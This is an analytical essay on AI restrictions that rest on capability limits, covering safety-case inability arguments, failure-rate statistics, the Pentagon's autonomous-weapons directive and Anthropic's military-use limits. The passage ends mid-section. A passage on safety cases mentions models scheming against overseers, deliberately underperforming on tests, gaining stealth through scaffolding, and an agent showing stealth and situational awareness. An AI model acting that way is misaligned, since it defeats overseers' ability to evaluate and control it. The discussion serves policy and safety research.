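# What happens to AI safety restrictions that rest only on current capability limits

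## Restrictions that rest on a system's limits, and how a limit is shown to have passed

Governments, armies, hospitals and companies restrict what artificial intelligence may do. The Pentagon has a directive on weapons that choose their own targets. Traffic regulators decide whether a car may drive with nobody at the wheel, and medical regulators decide whether software may prescribe. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) publish policies on when they would add safeguards or stop. People often defend these restrictions by pointing to what the systems cannot yet do. That can be a good defense, but it can stop being true as the systems improve, and then somebody has to decide what to do with the rule.

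### Two kinds of ground

A capability-based restriction is a rule that people defend on the ground that a system does not yet perform well or reliably enough. A learner driver, for example, may not drive alone. The rule exists because the learner can't yet do so safely, not because driving alone is wrong, so it ends when the learner passes a driving test.

The reason for a principle-based restriction would still hold if the system performed perfectly. The rule against opening other people's letters is an example, because someone who opened them without tearing an envelope and understood every word would intrude just as much as a clumsy reader, and probably more.

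In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave different kinds of reasons for two restrictions on military use. It did not believe current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it believed that mass domestic surveillance of Americans violated fundamental rights. The day before it gave these reasons, Anthropic had granted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Better models would therefore weaken its objection to the weapons, but they would not weaken its objection to surveillance and might strengthen it, since a more capable model can put together a fuller picture of a person's life.

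A single rule can rest both on a system's limits and on reasons that don't depend on them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons a regulator might require a person in an automated decision. Several concern performance, such as catching errors, adjusting for unusual cases, or taking over when the system breaks down. Others, such as giving reasons to the people affected, respecting their dignity, or having somebody to hold responsible, would still apply if the system were flawless. One reviewer often fills several of these roles at once.

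A rule might require an official to approve every accusation of benefit fraud. If the fraud-detection software stopped making mistakes, the official would no longer be needed to catch errors, but the claimant might still deserve an explanation from a person. If the rule's supporters had argued only from error rates, because error rates persuade people, they would have no argument on the record once the software improved, even if they had always cared about dignity.

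### Two directions

In weapons, cars and medicine, a ban holds until the system is good enough. AI companies' safety frameworks instead add restrictions as models become more capable. Work continues without extra safeguards until a model reaches a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards, or a halt, will apply.

Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon also carries the opposite risk from testing a diagnostic program. The danger is underrating the model, because a careless test finds nothing and the model is released without the safeguards. With a diagnostic program, the danger is overrating it, so a careless test ought to leave the ban in place.

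Developers whose models have not crossed a threshold rely on an inability argument, which claims that a model needs no extra safeguards because it is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what this argument must establish. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists the ways users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing held them back. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are easier to run than the real thing and which a model would have to manage to carry out any of those plans. The model must fail these tasks even after being trained on them, and the developer must show that the training would have brought out the ability if the model had it. The developer must also argue that the model will not become more capable while in use, and that the red team was about as inventive as real adversaries.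 *Safety Cases* notes that this last claim could be difficult to justify, because users keep finding better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory.

They expected developers to rely on inability arguments only for a while. Developers would then argue from control (the model could do harm, but the measures around it prevent this), then from trustworthiness (it could do harm, but reliably won't), and eventually from deference to AI advisers that people have found credible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly forecasts that early cases would probably rest on inability, and that developers would need some other argument once models crossed dangerous thresholds.

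*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 at an imagined robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. DeepMind had argued that the model could not scheme (pursue hidden aims against its overseers) well enough to cause severe harm inside Google. Barrett and colleagues objected that the tests were narrow and had no safeguard against a model that deliberately underperforms, and that scaffolding might add stealth that the tested model lacked. They also found that the human scores used for comparison were noisy, and that on two of five tasks the comparison between model and people was reversed.

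The case also relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model, so Barrett and colleagues thought one could call it a control argument under another name. They planned to drop the inability part and rely on controls. They wrote that inability arguments will likely no longer be viable for the most capable systems, and cited a recent security incident in which an OpenAI agent had shown stealth and awareness of its own situation.

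### What can become of the rule

When capability rises, a restriction that rested on a limit can go several ways:

1. It lapses because its ground is gone.
2. It lapses before the evidence is in.
3. It becomes a performance standard, so that "never" turns into "only below this failure rate".
4. It survives on a new ground.
5. It lapses, an accident follows, and somebody restores it.

A rule that lapses because the reason for it is gone has not failed, just as a learner driver's restrictions have not failed when they end after the driver passes the test. Keeping the rule after that would do harm, such as leaving patients without treatment or allowing crashes that a better driver would have avoided, without making anyone safer. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), found it "revolting" when the grounds of a law had vanished long ago and "the rule simply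 persists from blind imitation of the past". But a justified lapse and a premature one look identical from outside. Telling them apart requires knowing what evidence the decision-maker had at the time. A good record afterwards doesn't settle it, since a premature decision can turn out well by luck.

Under aviation's mature performance standard, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a model for how to treat rare disasters. Unlike a ban, such a standard doesn't become outdated as systems improve, because a better system passes it.

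In 1881, Holmes described how a rule can survive on a new ground in *Early Forms of Liability*, the opening lecture of his book on the common law. A need creates a rule, the need disappears, the rule stays, and clever people then look for a reason to explain it. His example was the rule that the owner of a fierce animal must pay for the damage it does after escaping, even if the escape was nobody's fault. Jurists explained this as a penalty for the carelessness of keeping such an animal. Holmes traced it to vengeance on the animal, which the owner could originally buy off. The newer reason for a restriction may well be the better one, and finding it late is not dishonest, but it needs its own defense because the old evidence of the system's incapacity no longer supports the restriction.

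Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency as a case where human review was added after an automated system failed. Without any human involvement, the agency's MIDAS system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes many of them never checked, charged those who did not answer, and began taking their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. After a class-action lawsuit, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

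### What "reliable enough" leaves open

Nearly every capability-based restriction is justified by some version of the claim that the system is "not reliable enough". The vagueness of that phrase matters a great deal once somebody claims that the system has become reliable enough.

Suppose two AI agents each complete half of their tasks on average. One always succeeds on the same half and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The first agent's failures are predictable, so people can plan around them. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running every task several times, taking the success rate $\hat{p}$ for each, and averaging $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over the tasks. The predictable agent scores 1, and the random one scores close to 0 over enough runs. The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24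 months of releases had brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. Models have improved since, but whatever the current numbers, a higher average is weak evidence of consistency.

Such evidence is weaker still about the worst case. Rabanser and colleagues left safety violations out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent. How bad a worst case people should tolerate is partly a moral question. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, for instance, argue that even some lethal malfunctions by military robots could be permissible.

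A test may also fail to cover conditions that arise in use, and Clymer and colleagues distinguish two such problems. In distribution shift, the world differs from the test, as when millions of users together put far more effort into breaking a model's safeguards than its evaluators did. Black swans are inputs too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo on the road at night, which a human driver would steer around even if they had never seen one.

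Copying makes both problems worse. A thousand copies of one diagnostic model share the same blind spots, while a thousand doctors have different ones. Researchers call the resulting worry algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes it as the concern that when institutions all use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures the size of this problem in forecasting. Ten agents running the same model bet on yes-or-no questions, and their errors had a correlation $\rho$ of roughly 0.68. By a standard formula, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten was right 67.6 percent of the time, give or take 5.2 points, and a single agent working alone was right 70.2 percent of the time, so the other nine added no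 detectable accuracy.

Mixing models from different companies helps less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. If that pattern holds, systems will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but the remaining mistakes will increasingly be the same across systems.

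"As good as a human", like "reliable enough", is an indefinite standard until someone chooses the human baseline, meaning the people whose measured performance at the same task the system is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That seems sensible for general ability but useless for radiology, where the baseline should be radiologists, and someone would still have to choose between the average radiologist, the best one and one who is tired after a night shift. Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier, free of bias and fear, who does not exist.

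It is also a mistake to accept a human baseline just because it reflects how people actually perform. In Michigan, 44 percent of the fraud accusations that involved a human reviewer were wrong, so a machine could do better and still be unacceptable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, says developers who use a human baseline should report the human results with their statistical uncertainty and explain how the test for people differed from the test for the model. This at least lets readers see what baseline was chosen.

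### What a clean record proves

The evidence for lifting a restriction is often a series of trials in which nothing went wrong, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated.

Let $p$ be the true failure rate. The system gets through one trial with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

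$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $np \approx 3$ and

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand trials are too few because a system that does fail once in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of completing them without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4,740.

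Showing that a system meets a very strict safety standard through failure-free operation alone is impractical. Showing a rate of no more than one catastrophe per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without one, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, so aviation engineers also analyze how each part can fail. Cars would likewise need to be driven an enormous number of miles, because deaths per mile are rare.

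The rule also applies to inability. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent. At that rate, a user who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Medicine has used the rule for decades to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also holds for subgroups. If only 150 of 3,000 clean trials took place at night, the bound for night-time failures is 3/150, or 2 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of any "no events" result should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. If the investigators would have noticed only half of the failures, the bound doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

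Two things invalidate the calculation. One is an update, because the trials are evidence only about the version tested, and companies revise AI models often. In Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical robotics company, the agent lost its permission to add code when the company moved from Gemini 2.5 to a successor, and did not regain it until the team had validated the agent again. Some of the old evidence may still apply after a small change, but the rule of three cannot be used to work out how much.

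The other is dependence between trials. The derivation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if knowing one trial's outcome doesn't help predict the next. Suppose the 3,000 trials were ten runs of the same model in each of 300 situations, and the runs in each situation were as strongly correlated as the forecasting agents' runs. Very roughly, each group of ten would count as 1.4 independent trials and the whole set as 420. The bound would then be about seven failures in 1,000 instead of one.

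The burden of proof therefore decides the outcome when a test is inconclusive. Suppose a regulator will accept one failure in 1,000, and a system has completed 1,500 independent trials without a failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is one in 500, so neither the manufacturer nor a critic can show whether the system meets the limit, and whoever has to prove the point loses. Under a ban, the party who wants it lifted ought to bear that burden. Under a capability threshold, no extra safeguards apply by default, so an inconclusive test favors the developer unless the framework requires proof that the system lacks the capability. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers make the case for safety and outside evaluators judge it, alongside a "risk case" for the opposite conclusion.

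### Four questions for each case

Holmes thought a body of law more rational when each rule came with a statement of the end it served and of the reasons for wanting that end. Few restrictions on AI are as tidy as that, so their history has to supply what the text leaves out. Four questions do most of the work:

- What ground did the people who made or defended the restriction state at the time?
- What evidence did anyone offer that the system had improved, and did it bear on that ground?
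- Who decided that the limit had passed, and did they stand to gain from the answer?
- What replaced the restriction, if anything did?

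## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

The US Department of Defense set its policy on weapons that choose their own targets in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive is an internal order to the armed services and the Pentagon's offices. It lets Pentagon officials approve a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself if they are satisfied with its design, testing and legality. People often mistakenly describe it as a ban on autonomous weapons, or as a rule that a human must stay "in the loop" and approve every attack.

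The directive was therefore a performance standard from the start, so it contains no ban that better technology could undermine. Better technology can still change how many weapons meet the standard, how many need approval, and how much evidence the officials think they need.

### A rule about failures

The current version of the directive is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its stated purpose is to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to hit, and it includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Failures can result from malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys, hacking or surprises on the battlefield.

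The directive's stated purpose is an almost purely capability-based ground for restricting autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wrote the directive to prevent errors such as a drone mistaking an ambulance for a troop carrier. That purpose gives no reason to object to a drone that kills, without error, the soldier its commander wanted dead, so it doesn't support the view that no machine should make the decision to kill.

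The directive's 2023 definition of minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, so the Pentagon does not aim for the lowest possible risk. The directive gives no number for "acceptable".

### Three classes of weapon

The Department of Defense classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system should attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
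- An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can step in and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones. Outside the Pentagon, people usually say that a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop" and a supervised one has a human "on the loop."

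A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify potential targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact, as long as an operator chose what to attack. A "fire and forget" missile that locks on after launch can also qualify as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on.

A weapon's class therefore says little about how advanced it is. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and attack radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s and was arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Anduril's much newer Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether to attack each target.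 It is semi-autonomous in practice because people have chosen to use it that way. A change of procedure would make it autonomous without any improvement in the drone, although the directive forbids combatant commanders to do this without specific approval.

### The swarm and the scattered tanks

Just Security uses a hypothetical case to argue that the border between the classes needs clarifying. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover.

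At launch the swarm looks semi-autonomous. An operator chose the target, and "a particular formation of enemy tanks" is one of the directive's own examples of a specific target group. After the tanks scatter, the class depends on what the designers intended the swarm to do next:

1. **It breaks off or asks the operator for a new decision.** The swarm is semi-autonomous. The directive requires this behavior of any weapon that can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.
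2. **It attacks the same tanks, having tracked each one since the operator selected the group.** The swarm is probably still semi-autonomous, because the operator did choose these tanks. But a specific target group must be a "discrete group", and the definition doesn't settle whether a group that has dispersed is still one.
3. **It searches the area and attacks whatever enemy tanks it finds.** The swarm is autonomous. The definition states that a type of target, "such as a particular model of tank", is not a specific target group, so the drones are now doing the selecting.

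By this point the operator's original choice may not matter much. A tank driving at 30 kilometers per hour covers 10 kilometers in 20 minutes, so the tanks the operator chose could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometers. The same circle could also contain tanks that nobody selected and perhaps some whose crews are trying to surrender.

A swarm that searches would need approval from top officials even if an operator could abort the attack, because the exemptions for supervised weapons that use lethal force cover only defense. If designers intend the swarm to have an autonomous search mode, it needs approval even if the tanks never move.

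Better technology can take a weapon out of this process without any change to the rule. A swarm that loses track of tanks in smoke and woodland has to either halt or start searching for tanks. If engineers improve its tracking, it can keep following the tanks that the operator picked, and its makers have a good argument that it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

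The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the environment. An air defense battery, for example, may have only seconds to respond to a salvo of missiles, which is too little time for anyone to approve each shot. The commander has to exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where to switch the battery on and what it may shoot at.

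The directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" is compatible with two different reasons for involving people. One is to catch the machine's mistakes, in which case the appropriate level falls as mistakes become rarer and might eventually be close to zero. The other is that a person ought to decide when to kill, which would keep the level the same however good the machine becomes. The directive incorporates the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, under which personnel remain responsible for how they use AI, but this doesn't require a person to choose each target, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picked its target hours after launch.

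A Pentagon official described the policy quite differently in mid-2026. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the official said the directive records the department's position that an operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive's policy or definitions, and much of the text explains how to get approval for weapons that work without a human in the loop.

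The statement is closer to the truth as a description of practice. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also knew of no direct Pentagon statement that none had been deployed. Still, "always" is hard to reconcile with the Navy's Aegis air defense system, which *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) gives as an example of a supervised autonomous weapon. In supervised mode, the operator can stop an attack but does not have to approve it.

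The Pentagon never promised to keep a human in the loop, which would have been a principle-based restriction. A future version of the directive could therefore allow much more autonomy without repealing any such promise.

### How much testing is enough

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must undergo "rigorous" hardware and software checks and realistic trials, however the Pentagon buys it. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against adaptive adversaries, stay within the time and area its commander intended, and be robust enough to minimize failures. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behavior. When engineers change a weapon after its first operational tests, testers must check that the change hasn't degraded critical safety features.

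How much testing is sufficient depends on how much harm an unintended engagement could do. This is sensible, since jamming the wrong radar does less harm than hitting the wrong building with a missile. The 2023 version requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive itself sets none. Without a threshold, an outsider can't use the rule of three to work out how many failure-free trials a weapon would need.

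Enemy adaptation also makes that calculation less useful. If enemy troops discover that a painted tarpaulin confuses the drones, they will use painted tarpaulins everywhere. The failure rate in war depends partly on the enemy's ingenuity, which testers cannot measure by running more trials against last year's decoys. The Department of Defense requires reviewers to verify before fielding that programmers can correct unintended behavior quickly, and it requires monitoring afterward. Both requirements help, but by imposing them the department also acknowledges that some failures will appear only in use.

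### Who approves, and which weapons skip approval

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, a process called senior review. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

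In the first round they verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there is a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. In the second they verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that operators have adequate training and an interface they can understand, and that lawyers have completed their review.

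All of these officials work for the department that wants the weapon, and the acquisition chief's job is to buy weapons. They also have good reasons to be careful, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may attack American troops. But nobody outside the department has a vote on whether a weapon has become reliable enough.

Several kinds of weapon skip senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
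- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms, such as ships, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again with only equipment as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as electronic jamming.

The directive doesn't give a reason for the restriction to equipment, which the Pentagon calls "materiel". A likely reason is that sensors can tell an incoming aircraft from its surroundings more easily than they can tell a combatant from a civilian. If so, this restriction also rests on a capability limit, and the case for it would weaken as sensors improved. A moral objection to machines choosing to kill people wouldn't fully explain the restriction, because a bomber with a crew inside counts as materiel.

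The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive senior review for "urgent military need". The waiver doesn't cover the separate section on testing, so the military would still have to test the weapon, but the three officials would no longer have to verify the results. Congress has since taken an interest in the waiver, and LawAI, a legal research institute, lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the defense act for fiscal year 2026.

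### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and annotated the 2023 version when it came out. The main differences in Scharre's comparison are these:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for testing | "Ensure" that weapons perform | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do | Looser |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and possibly other constraints | Tighter |
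| Changes to an approved weapon | Not spelled out | New review if the software, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially | Tighter |
| Monitoring after fielding | Less extensive | Officials must watch for changes that call for more testing | Tighter |
| Supervised defense of bases and crewed platforms | Exempt if people were at the same place as the weapon | Exempt even if the weapon is elsewhere on the network | Looser |
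| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt | Looser |
| "Specific target group" | Undefined | Defined, with types of target excluded | Clearer |
| Approval by acquisition officials | One under secretary for both rounds | A different under secretary for each round | Reorganized |
| Request for a waiver | Officials ask jointly | Any one of them may ask | Looser |

Scharre thought the essence of the review process was largely unchanged and that the most significant clarification was the definition of a specific target group. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that the drafters had made the current version adaptable to new technologies. Both men had worked on the documents they were describing, so their approval is unsurprising.

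The drafters tightened the requirements for weapons that go through senior review, but they also let more weapons skip it. Which change matters more depends on how many weapons fall into each group, and the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish those numbers.

The 2023 version probably also led to senior review of some weapons that would not have received it under the old one. Before then, the purchasing process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed senior review, and it was unclear where to send a request. Officials must now document any finding that a weapon is exempt, and a working group advises program offices that are unsure.

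The biggest relaxation concerns uncrewed vessels. Under the 2012 rules, the Navy would have needed senior approval to put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on a ship with nobody aboard. The 2023 rules removed that requirement, and the exemption isn't limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks, as the one for crewed ships is. Scharre explains that the old requirement was valuable because people located with the weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text offers no evidence that remote shutdown had become dependable enough to replace them. The Pentagon may have had such evidence, but the public record doesn't show whether this safeguard lapsed because it was no longer needed or before anyone had checked.

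Elsewhere in the directive, progress in AI led to an additional rule. The 2023 version requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. Scharre connects this requirement to the rise of deep learning after 2012, which produced much more capable systems whose workings are often hard to explain.

### The order to update, and the missing update

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. Section 3(a) gives the defense secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It also requires a yearly review "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The update must ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and that AI systems respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which is to speed up adoption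 and remove "unnecessary barriers" while ensuring that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's guardrails on military AI. That description fits the memorandum's tone, and the memorandum does rescind Biden's national security memorandum on AI. But section 3(a) doesn't specify which parts of Directive 3000.09 should become looser or tighter.

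Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande gave a stronger reading of the memorandum in *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They wrote that the memorandum put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time and "tied" it "to a moving technological baseline".

They are right about the schedule. Under the 2023 text, the Under Secretary for Policy already had to review guidance in light of new technology, but only "as necessary". A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), likewise explains annual reviews of key guidance as a way to keep pace with the AI frontier.

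"Tied" overstates the link, however. A rule tied to a technical baseline would specify a measurement and its consequence, such as a lighter review for weapons below a certain failure rate. Section 3(a) contains no measurement, and a review of the rules need not lead to a revision. More capable AI could also justify either stricter or looser rules, as the 2023 rule on explainable technology shows. The president has therefore tied the timing of reviews to AI progress, but officials still decide the content of the rules.

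Section 5(f) of the memorandum calls for standardized methods of testing and evaluating AI for national security within 120 days. The new directive was due a month before those methods, which might show how reliable the systems had become. The Pentagon has other tests it can use, but the order didn't require evidence of reliability before the update.

The 90 days from June 5 ended on September 3, 2026. As of December 8, no public report showed that the Pentagon had issued the update, and the 2023 version appears to remain in force. Part of the new policy may never become public, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be outdated six months later. By that estimate, a policy revised once a year would be out of date half the time.

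### Whether targeting software is a weapon

Bondar and Mande want the update to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon defines it as a weapon that can select and engage targets without an operator, and people usually apply that definition to the drone or the missile. But software can now combine sensor data, assign targets to hundreds of drones and choose when to strike. CSIS proposes that the definition cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one.

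The proposal follows the directive's own logic. If a central program picks the targets and simple drones fly where it sends them, the most important decision happens in the program, and a review of the drones alone will miss it. Bondar and Mande, who made the proposal, also want the United States to experiment with autonomous systems now, and argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from using them in Ukraine.

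The proposed definition would still leave a gap. Software that only recommends targets to a person doesn't engage anything by itself, so it would not count as an autonomous weapon, even if the person approved a thousand recommendations a day with barely a glance. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would reach any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than the definition they propose. A House proposal for the 2027 defense bill would address recommendations directly by requiring guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

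### Demand for autonomous weapons

The argument for loosening the rules is largely about competition. In NSPM-11, the White House complains that rivals kept deploying autonomous technology while previous administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy". Competition may be a good reason to accept more risk, but it does not show that unintended engagements have become rarer, which is the evidence the directive's stated purpose would call for.

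The military also has a practical reason for autonomy. Most drones need a radio link to an operator, and an enemy who jams the link can make them useless. A drone that selects its own targets can keep fighting without the link. Russia's V2U drone reportedly works this way, although CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish and that Russia has come closest.

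American spending plans have grown accordingly. The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million and requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times as much. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plans (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Once the command exists, it will have an interest in getting autonomous weapons through senior review quickly, but it will also be the first to suffer if they don't work.

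### Putting human judgment into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the yearly defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces that language to Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona.

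A restriction based on human responsibility rests on principle rather than on current capability limits, but it still allows a great deal of autonomy, because a commander can take responsibility for a weapon that selects its own targets. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The draft is more detailed than the directive about what operators need. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, switch to manual control in an emergency, supply monitoring data and record how they selected targets. NOTUS found that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like, which is a fair criticism because the list covers the equipment an operator must have but not how much the operator must decide. Read strictly, the bill would also make every autonomous weapon a supervised one, a much tighter rule than the directive's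 and hard to meet where jamming has cut the link to the operator.

The draft would also put the existing senior review into law, along with criteria for testing. It would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could show whether unintended engagements are becoming rarer. It would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

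The committee took a different approach to nuclear weapons. The draft prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, with no exceptions, even for AI that performs well.

Advocates of legislation object that the Pentagon can easily change its own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined and that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Horowitz was less worried about a rewrite, and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability. But he too wanted Congress to protect the place of humans in decisions about force. It is reasonable to leave reliability to the military and the human role to Congress, because an army has its own reasons to want weapons that hit the right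 target, but fewer reasons to keep a person in the decision once the weapon does that better alone.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on December 8, 2026. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the two chambers had different plans for passing it, because the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a stopgap to keep the government funded. Neither chamber had yet passed the final version. Until a human-judgment requirement becomes law, it exists only in a Pentagon directive, and the Pentagon is already three months late in rewriting that directive.

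## Anthropic's two restrictions on military use of its models

Anthropic wrote two limits on the use of its models into its contract with the military. They make a useful comparison because Anthropic defended both to the same customer on the same day but gave a different reason for each.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means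 to enforce these terms.

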